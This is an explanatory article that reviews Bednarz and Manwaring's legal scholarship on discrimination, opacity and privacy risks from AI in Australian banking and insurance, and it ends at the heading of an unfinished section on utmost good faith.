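# Zofia Bednarz and Kayleen Manwaring on the legal risks of AI in consumer financial services

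## The 2021 chapter and the technology it describes

Banks, insurers and investment firms have long used statistics to decide whom to accept as a customer and what to charge. Many now leave part of that work to artificial intelligence (AI), and feed it far more information about each person than an application form holds. Much of the law that protects their customers predates this change. In 2021 Zofia Bednarz and Kayleen Manwaring, two law scholars at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney, examined whether that law still works. Their sixteen-page chapter, *Risky Business*, lists the ways customers can be harmed: discrimination, exclusion from services, invasions of privacy, unfair prices and "digital consumer manipulation", which means using personal data and behavioural research to exploit a person's biases, emotions or vulnerabilities for profit.

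The chapter appeared in *Internet and New Technologies Law*, a collection that Dariusz Szostek and Mariusz Załucki edited for the German publisher Nomos, at pages 59 to 74. Bednarz was then a research associate at UNSW and moved to the University of Sydney in 2022; Manwaring was a senior lecturer at UNSW. They wrote the chapter for readers in any country. It surveys harms and lists kinds of legal rules, but does not examine any country's statutes in detail. Three companion articles cover what Australian insurers are allowed to do.

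In *Keeping the (Good) Faith* (2021), Bednarz and Manwaring examine anti-discrimination law, the customer's duty to give an insurer information, and the duties the insurer owes in return. They assume that the insurer already holds the customer's data and do not discuss the law on collecting it. *Hidden Depths* (2022) covers collection, particularly of data that customers do not expect an insurer to gather and use. *Insurance, Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2021) examines Chapter 7 of the Corporations Act, the part of Australian company law that governs firms selling financial products. Bednarz and Manwaring's detailed legal analysis is therefore mostly about insurance, and their discussion of banks and investment firms is more general.

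### Prediction from correlation

The AI at issue is machine learning, in which a program called a model finds patterns in past data and uses them to predict or decide about new cases. A lender might give the model records of several hundred thousand old loans, each listing facts about the borrower, including whether they repaid. The model adjusts its internal settings until its predictions fit those records reasonably well, and then scores new applicants.

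Bednarz and Manwaring stress that the model uses correlations without reasoning about what causes people to default, so a prediction that holds for a group may be false for an individual borrower. Suppose that 4 in 100 people who shop online late at night fail to repay, compared with 2 in 100 of everyone else. A model that marks down every night shopper is using a real pattern, but 96 of every 100 people it marks down would have repaid. Bednarz and Manwaring cite studies in which models inferred sexual orientation from photographs of faces and suicidal tendencies from Twitter posts. They doubt how far anyone should trust such inferences about an individual, and point out that accuracy also depends heavily on the training data.

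Bednarz and Manwaring call the material these models work on "Big Data" and define it by its volume, velocity and variety. Volume is the quantity of data, usually more than a terabyte (about a trillion bytes) and growing. Velocity is the speed at which new records arrive and old ones change, which forces a firm to process them quickly for the results to be useful. Variety means that the data come from different databases and in different forms, such as numbers, text, images, sound and video. Variety probably matters most to a customer. Older statistical models needed structured data with variables chosen in advance, but many newer ones can use unstructured data and select the features themselves, so a firm can draw conclusions from information that nobody collected for insurance or credit.

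### Opacity

A model is opaque when outsiders, and sometimes the firm itself, cannot tell why it produced a result. Bednarz and Manwaring take their account of opacity from a 2016 article by Jenna Burrell, a Berkeley sociologist and computer scientist, who traced it to three sources. The first is secrecy. Firms hide their models to protect trade secrets, to stop people gaming them, or to keep regulators away from dubious practices. The second is lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read code or follow the design of an algorithm. The third is complexity. A system may have too many parts and too many engineers for any one person to understand, or the interaction between a large dataset and the way the model processes it may be impossible to explain, even for the people who wrote the program.

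A court can order a firm to open its files, and a customer can hire an expert, but neither helps much with that last form of complexity. Bednarz and Manwaring explain its sources in their companion article on insurance. A model may learn from billions of examples, each with thousands or tens of thousands of features, and its logic changes as it learns. The weights it gives its inputs need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. Their example is Deep Patient, a system that predicted the onset of schizophrenia and other psychiatric disorders in hospital patients with some accuracy, though its developers admitted that they did not know how it did so.

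Some techniques can explain single decisions. One estimates how much each feature contributed to the result. Another describes what would have changed the result, for example that your premium would have been half as high if you had driven 10,000 kilometres less last year. Bednarz and Manwaring report a 2020 study of firms' experience with such tools, which found persistent problems. The explanations could rest on spurious correlations, some suggested changes that no customer could make, and most needed an expert to interpret them.

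### From a shopping history to an insurance premium

Bednarz and Manwaring's best illustration is a model that researchers at Sears, the American department store company, designed in 2017 to recommend products. It turns a customer's history of shopping for groceries and clothes into a string of numbers, for instance 200 of them. Customers with similar habits get similar strings, which is enough to guess what someone will buy next, but no single number represents having a baby or a bad back.

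Bednarz and Manwaring go further than Sears by describing how a data broker, a company that trades in personal information, could produce such profiles and sell them to an insurer. The insurer would add the 200 numbers to the age, address and claims history already in its underwriting model (underwriting is an insurer's decision whether to cover someone, on what terms and at what price). The broker would disclose as little as possible about how it made the profiles, because its business depends on the method. If the insurer notices that a high value in the 37th position raises premiums, it may be able to measure by how much, but it still cannot tell what the 37th number represents. The 200 numbers together may also encode a person's race, sex or religion, although nobody put that information in.

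Bednarz and Manwaring conclude from this that neither the insurer nor the customer can know or demonstrate what the profile contains. That goes a little too far, because an insurer that knew its customers' sex could train a second model to guess it from the 200 numbers, and a high rate of correct guesses would show that the profile contained that information. But the test requires records of the characteristic itself, which an insurer will seldom have for race or religion. Bednarz and Manwaring also don't name any insurer that has bought such a profile. The purchase is their own extension of the Sears work.

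A documented case from Australian lending comes fairly close, though. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, described it in *Beware the gap* (2024), a review of the industry's use of AI. One firm used a model to score how likely applicants were to default, and a bad score could mean a smaller loan or none. About ten months after launch, an internal report acknowledged that the firm had developed the model with "limited understanding" of the outside supplier's platform on which it ran, and that critical parts of the documentation were missing. The report called the model a "black box" and said that nobody could explain its variables or how they affected an applicant's score. The firm kept using the model for several months, then replaced it with a simpler one. ASIC did not test whether any applicant had received a wrong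 score, so the case shows that the model was opaque but not whether it harmed anyone. The replacement also suggests that some opacity is a choice, since a model that the firm could explain was available.

### Why existing law may fail

Bednarz and Manwaring argue that some existing law usually applies to new technology. They list four bodies of rules that already apply here: financial services law, general consumer protection (including rules on fairness and misleading conduct), privacy and data protection, and anti-discrimination law. They think that in many cases these rules should protect consumers well once somebody applies them to the new facts.

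Bednarz and Manwaring see two ways the rules can still fall short. First, technology can make an old problem worse. They cite the Royal Commission, the Australian public inquiry into misconduct in banking, superannuation (retirement saving) and financial services, which reported in 2019 and found widespread misconduct towards customers. Firms that broke the law or exploited its loopholes before they had AI will presumably continue to do so, especially where the technology makes the conduct "easier to hide, cheaper, or more efficient". Bednarz and Manwaring put biased decisions and excessive data collection in this category. Second, technology can make possible a harm that lawmakers had not provided for, such as manipulation of customers through their own data, or personalisation so fine that some people can no longer get insurance or a loan.

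Where an old wrong has become easier to hide, the existing prohibition may be adequate, and the difficulty is detecting breaches. If the harm is new, there may be no prohibition to enforce. The line between the two is blurred, since insurers sorted people by risk long before they had computers, and personalised insurance mostly extends that practice. Intention is a further complication, because a well-meaning firm may discriminate through a model without knowing it. Bednarz and Manwaring note that some laws attach consequences only to harm inflicted knowingly, while others apply regardless of the firm's state of mind.

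Bednarz and Manwaring raised these risks in 2021, before much of the harm was visible, because of the Collingridge dilemma. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge observed that society can easily change a new technology but does not yet know what damage it will do. By the time the damage is plain, firms have built on the technology and customers depend on it, so change is slow and expensive. Bednarz and Manwaring worry that harmful business models in finance "may otherwise become too entrenched to be easily dislodged later".

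The dilemma does not settle whether regulating too early or too late is worse. Bednarz and Manwaring also warn that legislative overreaction can restrict innovation that would have helped consumers, for instance through cheaper or better-fitting products. In the insurance article they set a demanding condition for reform, that lawmakers should act only on evidence of real risks and proof that the existing rules are inadequate. This condition is in tension with their own account of opacity. If firms conceal their models, outsiders lack the evidence that would justify a new rule, and waiting for it could mean waiting until Collingridge's second stage.

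Bednarz and Manwaring's recommendations ease the tension but do not remove it. They recommend that scholars and regulators examine the law early, which does not have to mean legislating early, and that courts interpret existing rules by their purpose, so that a rule meant to prevent a harm in a branch office also prevents it in an app. They also want consumers to have accessible ways to seek redress, but a consumer who does not know that a model was involved may never think to complain about it.

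### How widely financial firms use AI

Bednarz and Manwaring's main figure in the 2021 chapter was 85%, the share of financial firms that used some form of AI according to a survey published in early 2020 by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance and the World Economic Forum. The figure is now dated, and it was always imprecise, because "some form of AI" covers much more than models that reject applicants. Bednarz and Manwaring had less evidence about decisions on consumers. They described Big Data analytics as standard practice in credit scoring, but reported only emerging evidence that insurers used machine learning in underwriting. They also acknowledged that corporate secrecy had left some of the practices and harms they discuss unconfirmed in finance, and that some of their examples were probably much simpler than the reality.

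ASIC could learn more because it could require firms to answer. It asked 23 licensed firms in banking, credit, insurance and financial advice to list every use of AI that affected consumers directly or indirectly, and counted 624 as of December 2023. All but two firms had at least one. Of these uses, 57% were less than two years old or still in development, and 14 firms planned to expand their use of AI within a year. According to ASIC, most uses relied on long-established techniques whose results people can interpret, but that was changing. Generative AI, which produces new text or images, made up 5% of the uses in operation and 22% of those in development. Outside suppliers had developed the models for 30% of all uses, including every use at four firms. Some firms could not name the technique inside a supplier's model, an example of Burrell's first source of opacity occurring between two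 companies.

The same review gives some support to those who think the danger is overstated. Firms mostly used AI to assist staff, and few systems dealt with customers directly. ASIC saw no firm in its sample using social media data in credit or insurance decisions, which the chapter treats as a real possibility. But the sample covered only 23 firms, a small part of the industry, and ASIC cautioned that firms' use of AI could change quickly.

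*AI for better insurance* (Bratanova, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) covers general insurance, which includes home, car and travel insurance but not life or health. Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, wrote it for the Insurance Council of Australia, the industry association. The report identifies five priority uses of AI: processing claims, detecting fraud, underwriting and risk assessment, predicting the impact of natural disasters, and internal compliance. In the foreword, the Council's chief executive mentions "early use cases" in underwriting and pricing, so by then insurers were openly doing what Bednarz and Manwaring had inferred from scattered signs. The report adds little about how widely insurers use AI, since its adoption chart reuses ASIC's numbers and misdates them to December 2024.

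Newer evidence comes from the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the financial soundness of banks, insurers and superannuation funds. In late 2025 it examined a group of the largest and found that all of them were adopting AI. In a letter to the industry the following April, APRA (2026) described firms moving from internal productivity tools to applications that face customers, with many trialling or introducing AI to sort insurance claims and process loan applications. This goes clearly further than the cautious use ASIC had recorded two years before. APRA also found that suppliers' models and training data were often opaque to the firms that bought them, which limited checks for bias, and that boards relied too heavily on vendors' presentations.

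Using AI in lending decisions now looks common. Martin (2026), in *Australian lenders race to adopt AI, but their data isn't ready*, reports Experian research in which 72% of Australian lenders used AI in underwriting, here meaning the decision to lend, while 3% considered their data fully ready for it. Experian sells data and decision software to lenders, so it has an interest in both numbers. *Most brokerages experimenting with AI lack a formal policy to govern it* (San Jose, 2026) reported in October that 91% of insurance brokerages had engaged with AI in some way, according to research by their association, NIBA. A month later, APRA's John Lonsdale said that two of the regulator's three concerns about AI had escalated, according to Wood (2026) in *Regulator says AI threat has worsened and governance still lags*. iTnews' *ASIC to review banking sector AI use and customer impacts* reports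 that ASIC will review how banks use AI and how it affects their customers, with particular attention to emerging uses.

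## Discriminatory and unexplained decisions

When a lender trains a model on its past loans, the training data includes any unfairness in those lending decisions. Anti-discrimination law restricts different treatment based on protected attributes such as sex, age, race and disability. Discrimination is direct when a firm treats someone worse because of such an attribute, and indirect when a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Both kinds can occur without a computer, and Bednarz and Przhedetsky (2023), in *AI Opacity in the Financial Industry and How to Break It*, recall insurers that set up offices on the upper floors of buildings without lifts so that disabled people would struggle to reach them. Their chapter, in the Cambridge collection *Money, Power, and AI*, deals mainly with credit, which Bednarz's earlier articles with Manwaring discuss only in passing.

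### How a model comes to disfavour women

Bednarz and Manwaring give the example of a bank that for decades lent mostly to men, because men usually earned the household's income. Nearly all the safe loans in its records therefore went to men. A model trained on those records links being male with being a good borrower, so it gives a woman who applies today a lower score than a man with the same income. Training does not correct this, because the bank set safe and profitable loans as the goal, and turning women away appears to serve that goal in the old records.

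The example doesn't specify what the model predicts, and the remedy depends on that. A model that predicts whether the bank's staff would have approved a loan will reproduce their prejudices, which the bank can avoid by having the model predict repayment instead. But the bank has no repayment records for the women it refused, so a repayment model has little data on women and relies on patterns found among men. A gap in employment might be a warning sign for a male borrower but show only that a female borrower had a child. The bank cannot correct this without the missing repayment data.

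Bednarz and Manwaring rely on a 2020 technical paper by the Australian Human Rights Commission, which describes both problems and adds others, such as records that no longer match present conditions. The paper also covers groups that are less profitable to serve because of past or continuing disadvantage. That case is the most awkward, since the model's predictions may be accurate and a firm that corrects them may lose money. Bednarz and Przhedetsky warn that if a bank rejects people who would have repaid and then trains its next model on those rejections, it reinforces the bias.

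### Proxies

Deleting the protected attribute from the data rarely solves the problem, because a model can use a proxy, which is other data correlated with the attribute. Suppose 6% of a lender's female borrowers and 4% of its male borrowers defaulted. The lender deletes the column that records sex but keeps its customers' card purchases. Women make up 90% of the customers of one clothing shop and 10% of the customers of another. If shopping itself has no bearing on repayment, 5.8% of the first shop's customers will have defaulted and 4.2% of the second's. A model trained without the deleted column will give lower scores to people who buy at the first shop, including the men. With hundreds of such clues, it can infer most borrowers' sex and reproduce nearly the whole gap between women and men in its predicted default rates.

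Bednarz and Manwaring suggest that clothes, Facebook likes and Netflix selections can be proxies for sex, and that membership of certain Facebook groups, grocery shopping and Google searches can be proxies for disability. Some proxies are much harder to foresee, so a list of forbidden data would be unlikely to include them. Bednarz and Przhedetsky cite a study in which liking the "Hello Kitty" page on Facebook correlated with being African-American, Christian, a Democrat and slightly younger than average.

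Firms therefore have to test their models for bias, but privacy law makes this harder. To find out whether a model disadvantages women, a bank must know its customers' sex so that it can compare results for women and men. De-identification, the removal of details that could reveal who someone is, usually removes sex, health and ethnicity as well. Firms have a good reason to de-identify data, since the data then no longer count as personal information under the Privacy Act, but they can no longer measure any bias that may remain. Bednarz and Manwaring cite Onfido, which verifies people's identity remotely for banks, as a company that met this problem in practice. Competition makes the problem worse because firms do not share their datasets, so each can test a model only on its own past customers. A firm could keep the protected attributes in a separate file for testing, but that file would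 bring back the privacy obligations that de-identification had removed.

### The insurance exemption

Insurance involves treating people differently, and Australian law partly allows this. Federal legislation prohibits discrimination by age, disability, sex and race when providing services, and some states add other attributes, such as occupation. Insurers have an exemption for age, disability and sex, but not for race.

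Bednarz and Manwaring set out the exemption's two routes in *Keeping the (Good) Faith*. An insurer must normally base the discrimination on actuarial or statistical data on which it is reasonable to rely, and the discrimination must also be reasonable given the data and any other relevant factors. The insurer may justify the discrimination by other relevant factors alone only if no such data exist and it cannot reasonably obtain any. The Sex Discrimination Act does not offer this second route, so an insurer that treats women and men differently without adequate data has no exemption.

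Some uses of AI fit the first route easily because the insurer knows what the program looks for and why it matters. For example, an insurer might have a program search applicants' social media for signs of smoking or paragliding and then apply published statistics about the risks. A model that finds its own patterns fits less easily. In *Ingram v QBE Insurance* (2015), a Victorian tribunal held that a blanket exclusion of mental illness was unlawful discrimination. According to Bednarz and Manwaring, the case requires an insurer to show that it knew and applied the relevant evidence when it made its decision. Statistics that it finds afterwards do not count, even if they prove the decision right. An insurer that cannot tell which features produced a premium will struggle to show what evidence it applied.

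Bednarz and Manwaring conclude that such a model does not apply "known actuarial or statistical data" and so falls outside the first route. The model's opacity also rules out the second route, because the insurer must still show what correlation the model uses, for example between someone's driving style and the risk of an accident.

An insurer could reply that its claims records are statistical data, that it tested the model against them before using it, and that it knew the results at the time. The Human Rights Commission's guidelines on disability accept an insurer's own experience as a source of data. Bednarz and Manwaring cite no case that decides whether evidence of a model's overall accuracy would be enough. Even if it were, the insurer could still be challenged on reasonableness, which arises on both routes.

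The leading authority on that question is *QBE Travel Insurance v Bassanelli* (2004), in which the Federal Court treated anything rationally capable of bearing on reasonableness as relevant, including what other insurers did. A court has to weigh the nature and extent of the discriminatory effect against the reasons for it, and an insurer using an opaque model may know neither. Under the Commission's guidelines, it also matters whether a less discriminatory option was available, and insurers cannot rely on untested assumptions. It is unreasonable, under the same guidelines, to infer a disability merely because someone consulted a doctor. If that is right, inferring one from a person's internet searches seems even harder to defend.

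Bednarz and Manwaring also suggest that using an opaque model could itself contravene anti-discrimination law, because it makes unreasonable treatment harder to question. They cite no authority for this, and it seems doubtful, because the provisions they describe prohibit unfavourable treatment, and a firm can use an opaque model without treating anyone unfavourably.

### Depression and car insurance

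Bednarz and Manwaring illustrate the difficulty of indirect discrimination with a car insurer whose model sets higher premiums, on average, for people with depression. The reason for the difference matters. In the first version of the example, the model sets prices by accident history, and people with depression happen to have worse histories. If 30 in 100 drivers with depression have had an accident, against 20 in 100 of the others, and the premium is $1,200 after an accident and $800 without one, drivers with depression pay $920 on average and the others $880. But a driver with no accidents pays $800 with or without depression.

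In the second version, depression predicts claims even among drivers with the same accident history. The model, perhaps through a proxy, sets a price of $900 for a driver with depression and a clean record, and $800 for other drivers with clean records. Bednarz and Manwaring regard this as discrimination against people with a disability. To show that it is reasonable, the insurer would have to prove that mental health predicts claims in its own right.

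The first version still disadvantages people with depression as a group, so it may well also be indirect discrimination on the usual definition, though the insurer can probably justify it. It also qualifies Bednarz and Manwaring's statement elsewhere that a model will inevitably discriminate if a protected attribute has predictive value. Here depression has predictive value, but it adds nothing to the prediction once the model has the accident records. More data about a customer can therefore reduce reliance on proxies, which is one of the better arguments for letting insurers have it. However, to tell the two versions apart, someone must compare drivers with the same accident history and know which of them have depression. Neither customers nor an insurer that has de-identified its data can do this.

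### What the known cases show

The largest documented case of discrimination in Bednarz and Manwaring's article did not depend on AI. In 2019 the Victorian Equal Opportunity and Human Rights Commission reported, after an eight-month investigation, that three travel insurers had issued more than 365,000 policies that unlawfully discriminated against people with mental health conditions. Together the three made up almost 40% of the Australian industry. Such blanket exclusions had already been held unlawful in *Ingram*. The inquiry is strong evidence that insurers broke a rule they had every opportunity to know about, but it does not show that models are biased. If anything, an exclusion printed in a policy is easier to detect than a pattern inside a model. Bednarz and Manwaring note signs of improvement since, including a new industry code of practice.

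Apple and Goldman Sachs launched a credit card in the United States in August 2019. Customers soon alleged that its algorithm gave men much higher credit limits than women, after husbands and wives who had applied separately compared their results. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated and concluded in March 2021 that there had been no discrimination. The differences came from each person's income, debts, credit score, missed payments and other credit history.

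Bednarz and Manwaring still find the case instructive, because customers could not see how their credit limits had been set and a regulator had to find out. Few customers have a spouse with the same finances whose limit they can compare with their own. The paper's examples of systems that did show bias come from technology companies, such as a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned because it disadvantaged women. Its argument that AI could bias financial decisions therefore rests mainly on how models work and on how financial firms have behaved without them.

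Bednarz and Manwaring want firms to test their models and keep out unreasonable differences between groups, but not to eliminate every difference. They concede that almost any decision procedure, especially insurance underwriting, involves some indirect discrimination, and that the law permits some of it. For example, a lender can hardly ignore income, which helped to explain the Apple Card limits, even where women earn less on average.

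### The right to written reasons

A customer who suspects discrimination can ask for an explanation. Section 75 of the Insurance Contracts Act requires an insurer to give written reasons, on written request, if it rejects an applicant, cancels a policy, declines to offer renewal or offers worse terms than it otherwise would. The General Insurance Code of Practice also gives customers a right to see the information the insurer relied on in assessing an application, claim or complaint, and the insurer may not unreasonably refuse access.

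Bednarz and Manwaring see two weaknesses. Customers have to suspect that something is wrong and then write to the insurer, and someone who gets a slightly high quote from an app has little reason to do either. Those who do ask may not learn much, because neither the Act nor the Code specifies how detailed the reasons must be. A submission to an inquiry into genetic information, which reported in 2003, proposed that applicants receive an explanation in layman's terms and the actuarial basis of the decision. The law still did not require this when Bednarz and Manwaring wrote. They acknowledge the objections that detailed disclosure costs money and may reveal commercial secrets.

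According to Bednarz and Przhedetsky, most countries entitle borrowers to some explanation of a lending decision, but the explanation rarely helps when a model has used many features. The American credit-scoring company FICO publishes the weights behind its scores, such as 35% for payment history and 30% for amounts owed, but borrowers still do not learn what counts as good or bad behaviour within each category. Australians can get a free credit report every three months, but a lender may combine the credit score with other data in its own model, which the report does not cover.

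### What a useful explanation would contain

Even an insurer willing to explain its decisions has to choose among imperfect techniques. Bednarz and Manwaring note that scores for each feature's contribution sometimes conflict with what people would expect, and that they mean nothing if the feature itself is unintelligible, like the 37th number in a shopping profile. Counterfactuals, which state what would have changed the result, are the most practical form of explanation for a customer, but the change they describe may be harder than necessary, even if it is possible.

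A third technique identifies the past customers whose records most influenced the prediction. Finding them is impractical in very large datasets, and a few unusual records can distort the result. The technique might help an engineer looking for bad training data, but an applicant can do little after being told that the records of claimants A, D and E raised the premium.

Bednarz and Przhedetsky favour requiring firms to give meaningful feedback, for instance through counterfactuals, partly because this would push them to be more open. But counterfactuals are a weak remedy for discrimination. An insurer could truthfully tell a woman that she would have paid less had she driven 10,000 kilometres less, while a man with the same record needed to cut only 5,000. Neither would learn of this difference from the explanation they received.

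In January 2019, New York's Department of Financial Services set a stricter rule. It told life insurers that use external data (data from outside the application form) to explain the reasons for their underwriting decisions. An insurer cannot justify a vague answer by saying a supplier's algorithm is proprietary. This removes one of the most common obstacles, since a firm that buys a model may have to take the supplier's word that it is fair.

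In 2021 Bednarz and Manwaring thought the circular's approach should confine insurers to features that actually cause risk. In a 2023 chapter, Bednarz and Przhedetsky describe it more cautiously, as requiring a "valid explanation or rationale" but not a direct causal link. For example, Android users are reportedly safer drivers than iPhone users. A strict causal rule would stop a car insurer from using that fact, but under the looser reading the insurer could perhaps come up with a plausible rationale for it. Bednarz and Przhedetsky also point out that the stricter rule might lead firms to collect still more data about people in order to prove causation.

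### The new duty to disclose automated decisions

Australia has chosen a milder rule, under which the Privacy Act will require organisations to disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies from 10 December 2026. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which regulates privacy, consulted on the duty in May. Its *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026) explains that the duty applies if a computer program uses personal information to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making one. The decision must also be one that could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The policy must then state what kinds of personal information the program uses, which kinds of decisions it makes alone, and which it helps a person make.

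Financial firms will find it hard to argue that this duty doesn't cover them. The explanatory memorandum gives a life insurance contract as an example, and the OAIC considers that restricting access to financial products clearly has a significant effect. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* points out that the duty extends to ordinary software and to cases where a person makes the final decision. Even a spreadsheet can qualify if its score is a key factor in that decision. The duty covers every decision made after the start date, even if the firm collected the information earlier, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act*. MinterEllison's *OAIC ramps up privacy enforcement* puts the penalties for failing the Act's transparency requirements at up to $66,000, which is a small sum for a large bank.

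In its submission to the consultation, *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026), the Insurance Council of Australia wrote that general insurers support the intent of greater transparency. The regulator, the OAIC, has since issued material to help organisations comply, which it announced on 30 September in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026).

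A woman refused life insurance will be able to read in the insurer's privacy policy that a program helps decide applications and uses, say, health and purchasing data. That gives her a reason to ask the insurer to explain its decision in writing under section 75, or to complain of discrimination. The OAIC expects this disclosure duty to help people use their other rights. But the insurer does not have to tell her that a program assessed her own application, or which data counted against her. The duty gives her no right to request information or contest the decision, and it does not require the insurer to disclose commercially confidential details of the system. Western Australia's privacy law goes further. Since July 2026 it has required the organisations it regulates to notify people of significant automated decisions, explain on request how the automation works, and let them ask for human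 intervention.

Bednarz and Przhedetsky would shift more of the work from customers to regulators, who could inspect a firm's code or run invented applicants through its model, even if the model is proprietary. Invented applicants seem particularly useful for detecting discrimination. A regulator could submit pairs of applications that differ only in sex, or in a likely proxy for it, and compare the results without needing an explanation of the model or any real customer's protected attributes. Choosing what to vary would be difficult, because a tester who had never heard of the Hello Kitty study would not think to include Hello Kitty as a possible proxy.

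## Insurers' use of data from outside the application form

Many of the most likely proxies in an insurer's model, such as grocery purchases and Facebook likes, come from outside the application form. In *Insurance Underwriting in an Open Data Era*, Bednarz, Dolman and Weatherall point out that applicants have to understand the form's questions and be able to answer them, and that too many questions put people off. External data avoid these limits, and the customer may not know that the insurer has the data.

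### From a loyalty card to a premium

Some companies that sell insurance already hold data about their customers. Bednarz and Manwaring give the examples of the supermarket chain Woolworths and the airline Qantas, which have branched out into insurance and offer discounts tied to increasingly detailed lifestyle data from their rewards schemes. Other data come from devices. By 2020 more than two million Italian vehicles carried trackers that recorded speed, braking, acceleration and time of use, and the British insurer Vitality collected activity data from customers' Apple Watches in exchange for discounts. Customers generally know about these arrangements, because they sign up to save money.

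Consumers are less likely to know about data brokers. InsuranceNewsNet's *Insurers have a lot of data about us* describes Resonate, a British tool from the analytics company Verisk that groups neighbourhoods by household composition, education, court judgments and affluence. An insurer using it could charge someone more because of their neighbours' court judgments. Other data firms analyse browsing activity and social media.

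Manwaring, Bednarz and Weatherall write in *How insurers skim your personal online data to price insurance* that a grocery history alone can reveal diet, household size, addictions, health conditions and social background. They add that insurers may be able to infer, or think they can infer, a customer's pregnancy or religious beliefs. A wrong inference can do as much harm as a right one. A model may classify a woman who buys nicotine patches for her father as a smoker, and she has no chance to correct the error because it isn't based on anything she told the insurer.

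It is uncertain how often Australian insurers use data from outside the application form. In 2021 Bednarz and Manwaring had evidence that American life insurers consulted applicants' social media accounts, but ASIC's later review found no firm in its sample doing the same.

### Extrinsic data and privacy law

In *Hidden Depths* (*Computer Law and Security Review*), Bednarz and Manwaring concentrate on extrinsic data, their term for data that consumers do not expect insurers to collect and use for underwriting. Data from a tracker that a driver installs to get a discount is external but not extrinsic. The brand of the driver's phone is extrinsic, even though the American insurance broker Jerry linked it to safer driving in an analysis of about 20,000 people.

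The article finds that only anti-discrimination law effectively limits insurers' use of such data to set prices, according to the University of Sydney's *Is your insurance company watching you online and is it legal?* (2022). Insurance law otherwise lets insurers choose their pricing factors in most kinds of insurance. The Privacy Act generally requires consent or another recognised basis before a firm buys, sells or shares personal information. But people consent when they accept the terms of a loyalty scheme or a social media platform, and have little control over what happens to their information afterwards. Insurers may also receive data in de-identified or aggregated form. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission warned in 2024 that firms could later re-identify people from such data.

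Bednarz and Manwaring set out four possible remedies, some of which other countries have explored. Lawmakers could ban insurers from using external data, or permit only specific factors. They could require transparency, including explanations of the models. They could also strengthen privacy law, with better notices and a rule limiting the collection, use and disclosure of personal information to what consumers can reasonably expect.

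A complete ban would be simple to state, but it would also end the discounts that careful drivers earn with a tracker. Even the Financial Rights Legal Centre, a consumer group, accepts in *Privacy Practices in the General Insurance Industry* (2022) that handling data is "the bread and butter of the insurance industry". A list of permitted factors seems more promising because it excludes every other factor, including unforeseen proxies such as Hello Kitty. But a permitted factor, such as an address, can itself be a proxy. Transparency helps only customers who can act on what they learn. Reasonable expectations are an unstable standard because they change as a practice spreads. Once enough insurers have advertised that they use shopping data, customers can reasonably expect it.

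The Privacy Act was under review when the article appeared. In 2023 the government agreed in principle to a related test, which would require firms to handle personal information fairly and reasonably even if the person had consented. The test could apply to loyalty schemes that now rely on consent. The 2024 amendments created the new duty to disclose automated decisions but did not include the test.

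### Who knows more about the risk

Insurance law was long based on the assumption that the customer knew more than the insurer. In *Carter v Boehm* (1766), the English judge Lord Mansfield explained that the facts determining a risk "lie most commonly in the knowledge of the insured only". The insurer had to trust the customer's account, so the law required the customer to volunteer whatever mattered. This was cheaper than having the insurer investigate everyone, and it discouraged fraud. But Mansfield applied the principle to insurers too. If an insurer covered a ship's voyage while privately knowing that the ship had already arrived, the customer could recover the premium.

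External data allow more insurers to know things about a customer that she does not know herself. A car insurer may know how often she brakes hard, which she has never counted. Only the insurer can know which facts its model uses, and a customer cannot be expected to volunteer her shopping habits if she does not know that they affect her premium. She still knows best about other facts, such as whether she has had chest pains. Bednarz and Manwaring report that some writers would nevertheless severely restrict the customer's duty of disclosure or even reverse it.

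The Royal Commission's study of the life insurer TAL shows how an insurer could exploit the old duty. A customer bought income protection insurance, which replaces earnings during illness, and was diagnosed with cancer shortly afterwards. TAL looked for a reason to avoid the contract (treat it as if it had never existed). It sought a retrospective underwriting opinion on symptoms the customer had before taking out the policy. TAL could then argue that it would have refused cover if the customer had disclosed them. The inquiry also heard an admission that TAL reviewed claims as a "fishing expedition", collecting all available information, even if it was irrelevant.

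The Commission did not consider AI in this case. Bednarz and Manwaring argue that technology would make such a search much easier, for example by letting an insurer look through a claimant's shopping and internet searches for early signs of illness. The insurer would not need to have used those data to set the premium, and could wait until a large claim arrived before collecting them.

### The customer's new duty

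On the Royal Commission's recommendation, Parliament replaced the duty of disclosure for consumer insurance. Previously, customers had to disclose every matter that they knew, or that a reasonable person would have known, to be relevant to the insurer's decision, whether or not the insurer asked about it. For contracts that consumers enter into, renew or vary on or after 5 October 2021, they need only take reasonable care not to make a misrepresentation. The insurer must therefore ask about the matters it considers relevant. For example, an applicant who doesn't mention stomach pain has not breached the duty if the insurer never asked about it.

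Under section 28 of the Insurance Contracts Act, an insurer has a remedy for misrepresentation only if it shows that it would not have entered the contract on the same terms had it known the truth. Bednarz and Manwaring suggest that an explainable model could help, because the insurer could enter the missing fact and see how the outcome changes. The insurer could do this with an opaque model too, since the comparison requires only the two results. But it would have to keep a copy of the model it used when it sold the policy.

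Collecting more data can weaken an insurer's position. The legal test of whether a customer took reasonable care starts from an average person, but also takes account of any of the customer's characteristics that the insurer knew about or ought to have known about. If an insurer's data show that a customer has a cognitive disability, that customer may be held to a lower standard of care when answering the insurer's questions.

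This leaves open when an insurer "knows" what its data show. The Act's older rule, which no longer applies to consumer contracts, covered matters known to an appropriate officer or agent, or contained in current official records. Courts have refused to assume that an insurer knows everything in its general paper files, such as a newspaper extract. Bednarz and Manwaring think digital systems make ignorance a much weaker excuse, especially if the insurer uses AI to draw inferences from the data.

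This is persuasive for recorded facts but harder to apply to probabilities. Suppose life cover costs a non-smoker $500 a year and a smoker $1,000. An applicant states that she does not smoke, but a model puts the chance that she does at 30%. The insurer does not know that she smokes, but if it charges her $650, it has included the suspicion in the price. If she did smoke and the insurer refused her claim entirely, it would have charged her for a risk and then not covered it. But she has not paid the full price for a smoker either, so a reduced payment might be fairer than a full one.

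### The duty of utmost good faith

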